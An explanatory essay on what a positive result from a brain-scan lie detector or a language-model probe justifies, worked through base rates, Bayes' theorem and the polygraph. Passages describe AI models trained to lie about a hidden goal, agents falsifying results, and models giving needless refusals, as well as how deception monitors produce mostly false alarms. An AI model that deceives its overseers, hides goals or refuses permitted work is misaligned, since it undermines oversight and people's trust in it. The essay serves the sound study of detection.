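# What a Positive Result Justifies When Beliefs or Goals Are Decoded from Brains and AI Models

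## What is being decoded, and what counts as a positive result?

Researchers use brain decoding and activation probing to infer a hidden state from recorded activity, either a person's brain activity or the numbers an AI model computes while it processes a text. Both methods use a decoder, a procedure that converts the recording into a label or a score. The target state is the one researchers want the decoder to detect, such as a lie, a memory of a crime, a belief, or a goal that the system conceals. A positive result is an output that indicates the target state. What people can conclude from it depends on how often the decoder errs, how common the target state is, whether the researchers labelled their examples correctly, and how many places they searched before they found a signal.

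In 2009 Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, was facing trial for defrauding Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. He said he had billed in good faith. His lawyer turned to Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold lie detection by brain scan. Laken scanned Semrau twice in one day, asking first about billing codes and then about charges for a test of involuntary movements. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010), Laken found Semrau "not deceptive" in the first scan and "being deceptive" in the second. Laken suspected fatigue, so he shortened the questions, scanned Semrau again two weeks later and found him "not deceptive". He concluded from the scans that Semrau was telling the truth, but agreed under cross-examination that he could not say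 whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully. The trial court kept the scans from the jury, which convicted Semrau on three counts of healthcare fraud.

The other case concerns two language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a property that researchers want to study. Both models denied having a certain hidden goal, and one of them was lying. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the two sets of transcripts had the same structure and a reader could not have identified the lies from the text. A decoder applied to the models' internal numbers flagged 94% of the lying denials and 3% of the honest ones. The researchers could check every flag because they knew which model had the goal, whereas nobody could check Laken's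 scans that way.

### What the recordings contain

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. When a large group of neurons fires together, it produces an electrical potential that brain tissue and skull weaken and blur before it reaches the electrodes. EEG can time activity to within milliseconds but locates it poorly, because many different arrangements of sources inside the head could produce the same pattern on the scalp. In *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, Warbrick (2022), who works for a maker of EEG equipment, calls scalp EEG an indirect measure of neural activity.

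Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which Laken used, is even more indirect. Active neurons use energy, so the body sends more oxygen-rich blood to the area, and the scanner detects the change because blood behaves differently in a magnetic field depending on how much oxygen it carries. The resulting three-dimensional map can be accurate to a millimetre or better, but the blood responds seconds after the neurons do.

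A map of blood oxygen means little by itself, so researchers compare conditions. They scan the same person lying and telling the truth, subtract one map from the other, and treat the difference as the trace of lying. In Semrau's scans, a display told him whether to lie or tell the truth on each question. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013) point out in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* that any other difference between the two conditions also survives the subtraction, so if the lying condition demands more effort, the map will show that effort too.

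Brain-based tests target different mental states. In an Indian murder trial, investigators used an EEG test designed to detect memory of an event rather than lying. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, an investigator reads out the prosecution's version in the first person ("I bought arsenic") mixed with neutral sentences, and software processes the brain's response to each. The investigator claimed that the recordings proved "experiential knowledge" of the murder. Stanford Law School's *Update on Indian BEOS case* (2009) reports that the court sentenced the accused and her husband to life in prison, and that the Bombay High Court later granted both bail.

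A language model's activations are easier to record than brain activity. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. The next layer computes a new list for each token from the old ones. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can copy the activations exactly and without delay, and can repeat the run as often as they like. But the activations are still hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance what the numbers stand for.

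### How researchers train a linear probe

A probe is a decoder trained on activations. Probes are usually linear, an approach that goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which proposed them for studying what the layers of a network do. Developers have since used probes as live safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes.

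Training starts with labelled examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement the model had reason to know was false. In many of the transcripts, a model gives an honest or a deceptive answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies yes or no. A "yes" is labelled "falsehood" after a deceptive answer and "honest" after an honest one. Using both kinds of example keeps the probe from learning only to detect the word "yes".

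The researchers then run each transcript through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer and token. Call them h₁, h₂, and so on up to h_d. The probe has one weight for each activation and one constant b, and it computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Suppose there were only two activations, 0.5 and 2.0, with weights 3 and −1 and a constant of zero. The score would be 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5. Training adjusts the weights until the examples labelled "falsehood" tend to score high and the honest ones low. The standard procedure, logistic regression, also converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. A cruder alternative, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes among its baselines, skips the fitting. Its weights are the average activations of the deceptive examples minus those of the honest ones.

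The last step is to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a positive result. A common method is to set the threshold so that only 1% of cases known to be honest score above it. The probe in the hidden-goal experiment was more complex than a weighted sum. It was a small transformer, the same type of network as the language model itself, and it read six layers at once, but it also learned from labelled examples and needed a threshold.

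### Counting the errors

We can apply the error rates from the hidden-goal experiment to an imagined set of 1,000 denials, 100 of which are lies. The figure of 100 is made up for the arithmetic.

| | Denial is a lie | Denial is honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags it | 94 | 27 | 121 |
| Probe does not flag it | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate:** the share of all cases that have the target state, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
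- **Sensitivity** (also called recall): the share of cases with the target state that the decoder flags, 94 of 100, or 94%.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of cases without the target state that the decoder flags anyway, 27 of 900, or 3%. The remaining 97% is the specificity.
- **Positive predictive value:** the share of flagged cases that really have the target state, 94 of 121, or about 78%.

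Someone looking at a single flag wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the probability that the flag is correct. Researchers usually publish the decoder's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Calculating the predictive value from these with Bayes' theorem also requires a base rate.

Laken's report confused the test's specificity with the probability that a positive result is correct. To explain away the scan that came out "being deceptive", he wrote that when someone who claims to be truthful tests positive, the test is right in only 6% of cases. But the 6% was a specificity from one study, in which the test had cleared only 6% of the truthful people. Peter Imrey, a biostatistician who testified for the government, objected that a specificity cannot show that a person who tests positive has a 6% chance of being a liar. For example, suppose 100 liars and 100 honest people take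 the test, and it flags every liar and 94 of the honest people. Of the 194 people flagged, 100 are liars, which is 52%. Laken was therefore right that the positive scan was weak evidence of lying, but he had no grounds for treating it as evidence of honesty.

Work on probes also very often reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the target state scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures how well a decoder ranks cases, without setting a threshold, so it is useful for comparing decoders but a poor guide to how one will perform in use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification.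 At 1%, it caught 18.9%. The catch rate can be this low because the AUROC averages over every pairing of a case with the target state and a case without it, while a strict threshold depends on the few cases without it that score highest.

The two rates in that example also have different units. The false-positive rate is a share of turns, while the sensitivity is a share of whole runs, and a long honest run has many turns that could set off a false alarm. Laken's verdicts had the opposite problem, because each one covered all the questions in a scan rather than any single question.

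### Beliefs, lies and goals

Researchers have to define the target state before they can count a flag as right or wrong, and the everyday words for it are imprecise.

A system's beliefs are what it takes to be true, and they can be wrong or leave out things that are true. A probe that sorts true sentences from false ones therefore does not necessarily detect what the system believes.

Someone who lies says what they believe to be false, while someone who makes a mistake believes what they say. (A liar with bad information can therefore tell the truth by accident, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that consequence in their own definition.)

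An intention can concern a single act, whereas a goal persists and guides many acts in different situations. A witness who lies once to protect a friend intends to deceive the court, but we wouldn't normally conclude that deceiving courts is one of her lasting goals.

Research groups differ on what a deception or lie detector should detect. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They distinguish it from error and from saying known falsehoods without that aim. Their examples of the latter include a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, which is probably producing a trained response rather than trying to influence what Alice believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin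 and colleagues (2026) count a model as lying whenever it contradicts what it would consistently say as its ordinary assistant self, even if a user has told it to play a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. Flagging the conspiracy theorist's claims is a correct detection by this definition, but under Smith and colleagues' definition it is at best unclear whether it is correct.

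### Four claims that people rest on a positive result

Suppose a probe flags a model's denial that it has a hidden goal. People might take the flag to support any of these:

1. The activations contain information that separates lies from honest statements.
2. This model is lying now.
3. This model has a lasting goal that it conceals.
4. Somebody should do something about it, such as withdrawing the model from use.

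Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, and slides from one to the next are easy to miss.

Good performance on fresh examples shows that information is present, but not that the system uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes this point about probes in general. High accuracy means that a property is decodable, but doesn't establish that the model depends on it in its decisions. Neuroscience has the same problem. *Decoding the Brain* scrutinizes the "decoder's dictum", its name for the inference from what researchers can decode to what the brain represents.

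The *AgentDecept* probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, recorded while the researchers replayed another model's runs, Gemini's, through GLM. The probe was not detecting GLM's own dishonesty, because GLM was only processing a record of what Gemini had done. The probe's AUROC of 0.979 supports the claim that GLM's activations carry information about deception, but not the claim that GLM was deceiving anyone.

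To conclude that a system is in the target state now, one has to rule out other things that could have raised the score. Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests for this, including one in which the model must answer "What is 7+6?" and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false one as "[11]", which obeys it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience instead of falsehood would flag the true answer and pass the false one. The researchers ran eight earlier linear probes through the three tests, and every probe failed at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues' two denials provide stronger evidence, since the wording could not have revealed the lie and the probe had learned from other material. However, the two models were trained differently, so their activations may differ in other ways too.

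Correctly flagging a model's denial that it has a goal shows, at most, that the model takes the denial to be false. This doesn't establish that the model has a lasting goal, because it could be wrong about its own goals. The researchers in the experiment knew about the goal independently, but with an unfamiliar model they would need to see the goal guide its behavior over time and in varied situations. The Semrau case had a similar gap, between what he believed during the scan and what he had intended years earlier, when he sent the bills. The jury had to decide what he had intended, but Laken acknowledged that a scan shows only whether a person believes what he is saying during the test, as Stranch (2012) noted for the appeals court in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*.

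Whether to act on a positive result depends on things that no recording contains, such as how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do and whether the proposed remedy works. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a critic, a model that judges how another is doing, had an AUROC of 0.94 but could still lower the success rate when it was allowed to intervene. Similarly, the appeals court in Semrau's case upheld the exclusion of the scans partly because nobody had properly tested the method outside the laboratory, and partly because the defence had arranged the test without telling the prosecution. The second reason would have counted against the scans however good the scanner was.

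## How do error rates and the base rate fix what a positive result shows?

The hidden-goal probe's predictive value of 78% was calculated from an invented base rate of one lie in ten denials. Testing the probe could not have revealed the real rate, because that depends on the models under investigation. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of the probe's flags would be correct.

### From error rates to a probability

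Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, and pick a case at random. The chance that it has the target state and the decoder flags it is p × s. The chance that it lacks the state and the decoder flags it anyway is (1 − p) × f. Adding the two gives the chance of a flag of either kind, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a yes-or-no flag, and doctors need the same calculation for every screening test. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives the example of a mammogram with a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 9% and a base rate of 1%, which result in a PPV of about 9%. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 who don't have it. Studies have repeatedly found that most physicians cannot do this calculation, and that people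 reason better with counts than with percentages.

The theorem is easier to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. If we divide the PPV by 1 − PPV, the denominators cancel:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × s / f

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds of the target state before anyone looks at the decoder's output. The likelihood ratio, s/f, is how many times more probable a flag is with the target state than without it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) states the same rule for medical tests. The decoder supplies only the likelihood ratio, which determines how far the odds move from an investigator's prior odds.

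Take an imaginary decoder with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so that its likelihood ratio is 95. Here is what happens when someone applies it to 100,000 cases:

| Base rate | Cases with the state | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

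As the base rate falls below 1%, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly every case already lacks the state, while the number of correct flags falls tenfold from one row to the next.

A flag is still strong evidence at a base rate of 0.01%. It raises the probability that the target state is present from 0.01% to 0.9%, and it narrows an investigator's search from 100,000 cases to about 1,010. But any given flagged case almost certainly lacks the target state, and someone told only that the decoder is "95% sensitive with 1% false alarms" is unlikely to guess that.

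A flag is an even bet when correct flags and false alarms are equally common, that is, when ps = (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

p = f / (s + f)

A positive result from the imaginary decoder is an even bet when the base rate is 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. For the hidden-goal probe, that base rate is about 3%. iBorderCtrl, a lie detector for travellers, does much worse. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) takes its sensitivity as 73.66% and its false-positive rate as 24.45%, so a flag is an even bet only if a quarter of all travellers are lying. If 5% are lying, the PPV is 13.69%, and if one in 1,000 is, it is 0.3%.

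The formula also shows that lowering the imaginary decoder's false-positive rate would make its positive results more reliable than raising its sensitivity would. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% lowers the even-bet point only from 1.04% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers it to about 0.1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and a defence stops 90% of attacks. If the defence wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions, 8.3% of its interventions are correct, compared with 47.4% if it interferes with 0.1% of them.

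### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known use of this arithmetic in lie detection concerns the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical response. After Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear scientist at Los Alamos, was accused of espionage, the US Department of Energy ordered polygraph tests for scientists in similar positions. Congress then wanted to know how well the tests worked, and the department commissioned the study published as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), as Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of the Polygraph* recounts.

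The Council imagined giving the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and to 10,000 employees of national laboratories, ten of them spies. The examiner can set the pass mark to catch 80%, 50% or 20% of the deceivers.

| Deceivers caught | Employees who fail | Spies among them | PPV | Suspects who fail | Guilty among them | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,606 | 8 | 0.5% | 4,800 | 4,000 | 83% |
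| 50% | 345 | 5 | 1.4% | 2,670 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 20% | 41 | 2 | 4.9% | 1,019 | 1,000 | 98% |

With the pass mark that catches eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, and nothing in the test distinguishes them from the spies. With the most lenient pass mark, nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies.

To get these numbers, the National Research Council linked sensitivity to the false-positive rate with the equivariance binormal model. This model assumes that the scores of truthful and deceptive people follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width that differ only in their averages. The Council set the test's accuracy index, another name for the AUROC, at 0.90. The averages are then about 1.8 standard deviations apart, so a cutoff that catches 80% of deceptive people also wrongly flags about one truthful person in six. The Council chose the model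 for simplicity and warned readers against taking the numbers literally, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold under any credible alternative.

An appendix, the National Research Council's *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, repeats the calculation for other base rates and levels of accuracy. These are the numbers of false positives for each true positive, with the pass mark set to catch 80% of deceivers:

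| Base rate | Index 0.90 | Index 0.80 | Index 0.70 | Index 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 | 741 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 | 73 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

(The example with ten spies works out at about 200 rather than 208, apparently because of rounding.) At a given base rate, a test with an index of 0.60, not much better than chance, produces less than four times as many false positives per true positive as a test with an index of 0.90. Lowering the base rate from one half to one in 1,000 multiplies the number of false positives per true positive by about 1,000, because the prior odds in the odds form fall from 1:1 to 1:999.

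An index of 0.90 is also a generous assumption for the polygraph. The National Research Council found a median index of 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets, covering 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 across seven field datasets. The middle half of all 59 lay between 0.81 and 0.91. The Council thought even this range probably overstated accuracy in real investigations, partly because laboratory subjects differ from the people examiners normally test and the laboratory conditions are artificially clear-cut. Nobody knows the true base rate in a screening programme. The Council could only set rough bounds, noting that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history.

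A flag is more likely to be correct in a group where other evidence shows that the state is more common. Criminal suspects are such a group, since the police have usually found something against them before the test. *Evaluating Deception* similarly recommends that automated defences check interactions only at high-value decision points. Other evidence can also come after a flag, because the posterior odds from one test are the prior odds for the next. Two flags from the imaginary decoder would multiply the odds by 95 twice, but only if its errors on the two occasions were independent. Running the same test again on the same person may well repeat whatever caused the first false alarm.

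### Meehl and Rosen's comparison

Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this argument almost fifty years before the Council did, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They addressed it to clinical psychologists, who were using personality tests to classify patients. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen had noticed colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy. A psychologist who knew that most patients with a disorder gave a certain response would conclude that most people who gave that response had the disorder.

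Meehl and Rosen proposed comparing a test with a rule that uses no test. If 95% of patients lack a condition, a psychologist who says "no" to everybody is right 95% of the time, so a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than that. Meehl and Rosen complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", so psychologists mostly couldn't make this comparison.

Suppose fewer than half of the cases have the target state. Compared with always answering "no", following the decoder corrects the answer in a share ps of all cases and makes it wrong in a share (1 − p)f. Following the decoder therefore gives more correct answers only if ps is larger than (1 − p)f. This leads back to the even-bet formula, because it is exactly the condition under which a flag is more likely to be right than wrong.

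The polygraph fails Meehl and Rosen's test badly when it is used to screen the 10,000 employees. Calling all of them loyal would be correct in 99.9% of cases. The polygraph is correct in 84% of cases with the pass mark that catches eight spies, 97% with the one that catches five, and 99.5% with the one that catches two. Among the criminal suspects, always giving the same answer would be correct only half the time, while the polygraph is correct in 82%, 73% and 60% of cases with the same three pass marks.

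Those percentages also show a weakness in Meehl and Rosen's criterion. In the laboratories, the polygraph makes the most correct decisions when it misses eight spies out of ten. Counting correct decisions treats missing a spy and wrongly suspecting an employee as equally bad mistakes. An agency that thinks missing a spy is much worse could reasonably accept flags that are mostly wrong, but it can't reasonably treat each flagged employee as a probable spy.

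### Why a high AUROC doesn't settle the matter

The AUROC compares a random case that has the target state with a random case that doesn't, so it doesn't depend on how many cases of each kind there are. *Evaluating Deception* gives an example with 100,000 imagined interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. As the share of attacks falls from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01%, the precision (another word for PPV) falls from 47.6% to 8.3% to 0.9%, while the AUROC stays the same.

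The AUROC also does not determine the likelihood ratio of a flag. In the spy example, the test's AUROC is 0.90 whichever pass mark the examiner chooses, but a failed test multiplies the odds of deception by about 5 when the pass mark is set to catch 80% of deceivers, by about 15 when it is set to catch 50%, and by about 51 when it is set to catch 20%. Calculating the likelihood ratio therefore requires the operating point, meaning the sensitivity and false-positive rate at the threshold actually in use. Even when the AUROC is very high, most flags can be wrong if the base rate is low. Under the Council's binormal model, the imaginary decoder with 95% sensitivity and 1% false positives has an AUROC of about 0.9975, but more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong at a base rate of 0.1%.

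Accuracy on a balanced test set, where half the examples have the target state, misleads in a different way, because it reflects a base rate that the researchers chose for convenience. In *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), language models read other models' responses and tried to identify, from the text alone, those with a hidden intention. Half of the responses had one. When GPT-4.1 looked for "safetyism", the paper's name for needless refusals and moralising, its precision was 82% and its sensitivity 99%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 22%. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, precision would be about 19% if only 5% of responses had the hidden intention.

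Some benchmarks now build a lower base rate into their scoring. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an AI system's unethical actions before it carries them out, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of unethical cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct at that base rate. By Bayes' theorem, a monitor that just meets both conditions has a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. But the 8% is an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is only the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. If the real rate were 1%, about 21% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. A sensible response to this uncertainty, given in *Evaluating Deception*, is to report precision across a plausible range of base rates.

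### A score just over the threshold

A high score is stronger evidence than a low one, but the ratio s/f is an average over all the scores above the threshold. It applies when we know only that the decoder flagged a case, not the score itself.

For a particular score, the likelihood ratio is the height of the curve for cases with the target state divided by the height of the curve for cases without it, both taken at that score. In the binormal model this has a simple formula. Measure the score x in standard deviations above the average of the cases without the state, and let d be the distance between the two averages. Then

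likelihood ratio at x = e^(dx − d²/2)

For the imaginary decoder, d is about 3.97 and the threshold is about x = 2.33. A score exactly at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, compared with 95 for the average flag. At a base rate of 1%, the probability that a case with this score has the target state is about 4%, whereas using the average ratio would give 49%. A score one standard deviation above the threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 205, which raises the probability to 67%.

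A borderline fail is even weaker evidence on the polygraph in the spy example. With the threshold set to catch 80% of deceivers, a score right at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so an employee who barely fails is hardly more likely to be a spy than she was before the test. These numbers assume that scores follow bell curves, which real scores may not, so they shouldn't be applied to a real decoder. But as long as higher scores are stronger evidence than lower ones, a score at the threshold must be weaker evidence than the average flagged score. A report that gives only the word "flagged" leaves out the score, which readers need to judge how strong the evidence is.

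### Correcting a probability learned on balanced data

Many probes output a probability instead of a bare score, and that probability depends on the examples used to train the probe. Researchers often train on equal numbers of lies and honest statements, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, which builds prior odds of 1 to 1 into the probe's output. An output of 0.99 therefore does not necessarily mean there is a 99% chance that the model is lying.

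The odds form makes the correction easy:

corrected odds = reported odds × (prior odds in use / prior odds in training)

A probability of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1. If the base rate where the probe is used is 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the corrected odds are 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. The probe would have to output at least 0.999 for the corrected probability to reach 50%.

With logistic regression, the weighted sum that the probe computes is the logarithm of the odds, so the correction only requires subtracting a constant (here 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999) from the term b. The weights and the ranking of the cases stay the same, which also explains why the AUROC doesn't change with the base rate.

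The correction works only if the original number is accurate for balanced data, meaning that 99% of the balanced cases that receive 0.99 have the target state. A small error near the top of the scale can change the answer a lot. If the probe is overconfident and the true share is 90%, the correct starting odds are 9 to 1, and the answer at a base rate of 0.1% is 0.9% instead of 9%.

### Do the error rates stay the same?

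All of this holds s and f fixed while the base rate changes. A good objection is that sensitivity and specificity depend on who is tested as well as on the test. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity, the proportion of people with a disease who test positive, doesn't specify which people. Severe cases are often easier to detect than mild ones, so a test's sensitivity depends on the mix of severe and mild cases in the population. Textbooks mostly allow the rates to be held fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for all practical purposes and leaves the exceptions to more advanced works.

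Doctors call this the spectrum effect, and Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated it. Each simulated person has a true value of some trait, such as blood sugar, and has the disease if that value exceeds a cut-off. The test measures the trait with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off. Lowering the population's average made the disease rarer and left fewer healthy people just below the cut-off, so the specificity rose. The likelihood ratio of a positive result also rose, by up to about tenfold, while the sensitivity fell.

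If decoders behave like this, the base-rate table understates the PPV, because honest statements in a population where almost nobody lies may look less like lies than the honest statements in the laboratory did, and so set off fewer false alarms. If the imaginary decoder's likelihood ratio rose tenfold, from 95 to 950, the PPV would be 49% instead of 8.7% at a base rate of 0.1%, and 8.7% instead of 0.9% at 0.01%. A tenfold improvement makes up for only a tenfold fall in the prior odds, which fall by a factor of about 10,000 between a base rate of 50% and one of 0.01%.

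A positive result can also show less than a test's published error rates suggest, because those rates depend on which people were tested. This is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor who is choosing a test for bacterial infection and expects 10% of his patients to have one. One study compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% each. With those figures, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection. A second study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lower the chance to 50%. The hospital study had compared clearly ill people with people who had no reason to be ill, and left out the doubtful cases in between. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative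 diagnostic methods* likewise finds that a sample of very sick and very healthy people can produce an accuracy close to 100%.

Tests of probes probably overstate their accuracy in ordinary use more often than they understate it. Much like the hospital study, researchers tend to train and test probes on plain lies and plainly honest answers, whereas ordinary use also includes fiction, jokes and honest mistakes. The polygraph gives some support to this concern. The National Research Council expected it to be less accurate in screening than in criminal investigations, because "Did you ever reveal classified information?" is vaguer than a question about one known crime, and an employee may be unsure what the truthful answer is.

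So the objection defeats the practice of taking error rates from one population and a base rate from another. Bayes' theorem itself is untouched, provided that s, f and p all describe the population in which someone is using the decoder. And one useful limit requires neither s nor f. The correct flags can't outnumber the cases that have the target state, so

PPV ≤ base rate / activation frequency

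where the activation frequency is the share of all cases that the decoder flags. Anyone can measure it by running the decoder on ordinary cases and counting, without knowing which flags are correct.

The Department of Energy's screening programme flagged 85 of the first 2,000 people it tested. If one in 1,000 of them was a spy, at most two of the 85 flags were right, or about 2%. Some of the programme's representatives told the Council that the tests were highly accurate, because all 85 people had eventually admitted to some minor breach of security. But the Council had also heard many times that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one minor breach. With a base rate of minor breaches close to 100%, picking 85 employees at random would have done about as well.

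## Can a mental process be inferred from activity in a brain region?

Unlike polygraph examiners, who have published error rates to work with, neuroscientists often rely on a looser kind of inference. They see activity in a brain region, recall that earlier studies found activity there during some mental process, and conclude that the same process occurred in their own experiment. Reasoning from brain activity back to a mental process in this way is called reverse inference. Forward inference, the usual method of brain mapping, starts from a process that the task presumably involves and looks for the activity that accompanies it.

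### The argument, premise by premise

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of arguments with this form:

1. In this study, brain region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people were (presumably) using mental process X.
3. Therefore people use process X in task A.

One of Poldrack's examples is a study of mother rats. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was more active when the rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. Poldrack admitted that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, uses this kind of reasoning to explain activity that nobody had predicted.

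The argument is deductively invalid because it affirms the consequent. According to premise 2, region Z is active when people use process X, but it may also be active when they don't. Similarly, rain comes with clouds, but a cloudy sky doesn't prove that it is raining. The argument would be valid if region Z were active only when people used process X, but hardly any region is known to be that selective.

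An invalid argument can still make its conclusion more probable. Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to assess how strongly reverse inference supports its conclusion, and never claimed that it is worthless. In his analysis, the likelihood ratio (which he calls the Bayes factor) measures how selectively the region responds.

### Broca's area and language

Poldrack estimated the factor for a famous case, the inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to language. He used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in the area and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it:

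| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

The region was active in 166/869 = 19.1% of the language comparisons and 199/2,353 = 8.5% of the others. The ratio of these rates is a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If the prior probability that a task involves language is 0.5, activity in the region raises the odds from 1:1 to 2.3:1, or a probability of 0.69. If the prior is 0.1, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2.3:9, or a probability of about 0.20. The lower prior is closer to typical use, because researchers mostly turn to reverse inference when their task wasn't designed to engage the process in question.

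Poldrack uses a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. By this convention, activity in the best-known language area of the brain is weak evidence of language. Inactivity is even weaker evidence against it, because the region was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others. Finding the region inactive therefore lowers a prior of 0.5 only to about 0.47.

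The factor also depends on the size of the region. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of four sizes around the same point and got 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. With a prior of 0.1, the posterior falls from 0.33 for the smallest cube to 0.16 for the largest. The part of the brain that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so activity in Broca's area probably has a factor of around 2. The estimate of 4.5 rests on less data than the others because a smaller cube contains fewer reported activations.

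These numbers are rough. Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, object that nobody knows how many of the 3,222 comparisons repeat the same or a similar task, and that repeats shouldn't count as independent evidence. Poldrack's own main worry was that BrainMap labels experiments with coarse categories such as "language" or "attention", whereas psychologists usually want to infer something much more specific.

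### Two things called a base rate

Poldrack illustrates Bayes' theorem with weather. In his example, it rains on 20% of days, the sky is cloudy on 30%, and it is always cloudy when it rains, so the probability of rain on a cloudy day is 0.2/0.3, or 67%. He calls the 30% the "base rate", meaning how often the evidence (clouds) occurs for any reason. In medical screening, "base rate" refers to how common the condition is, which corresponds to the 20% for rain.

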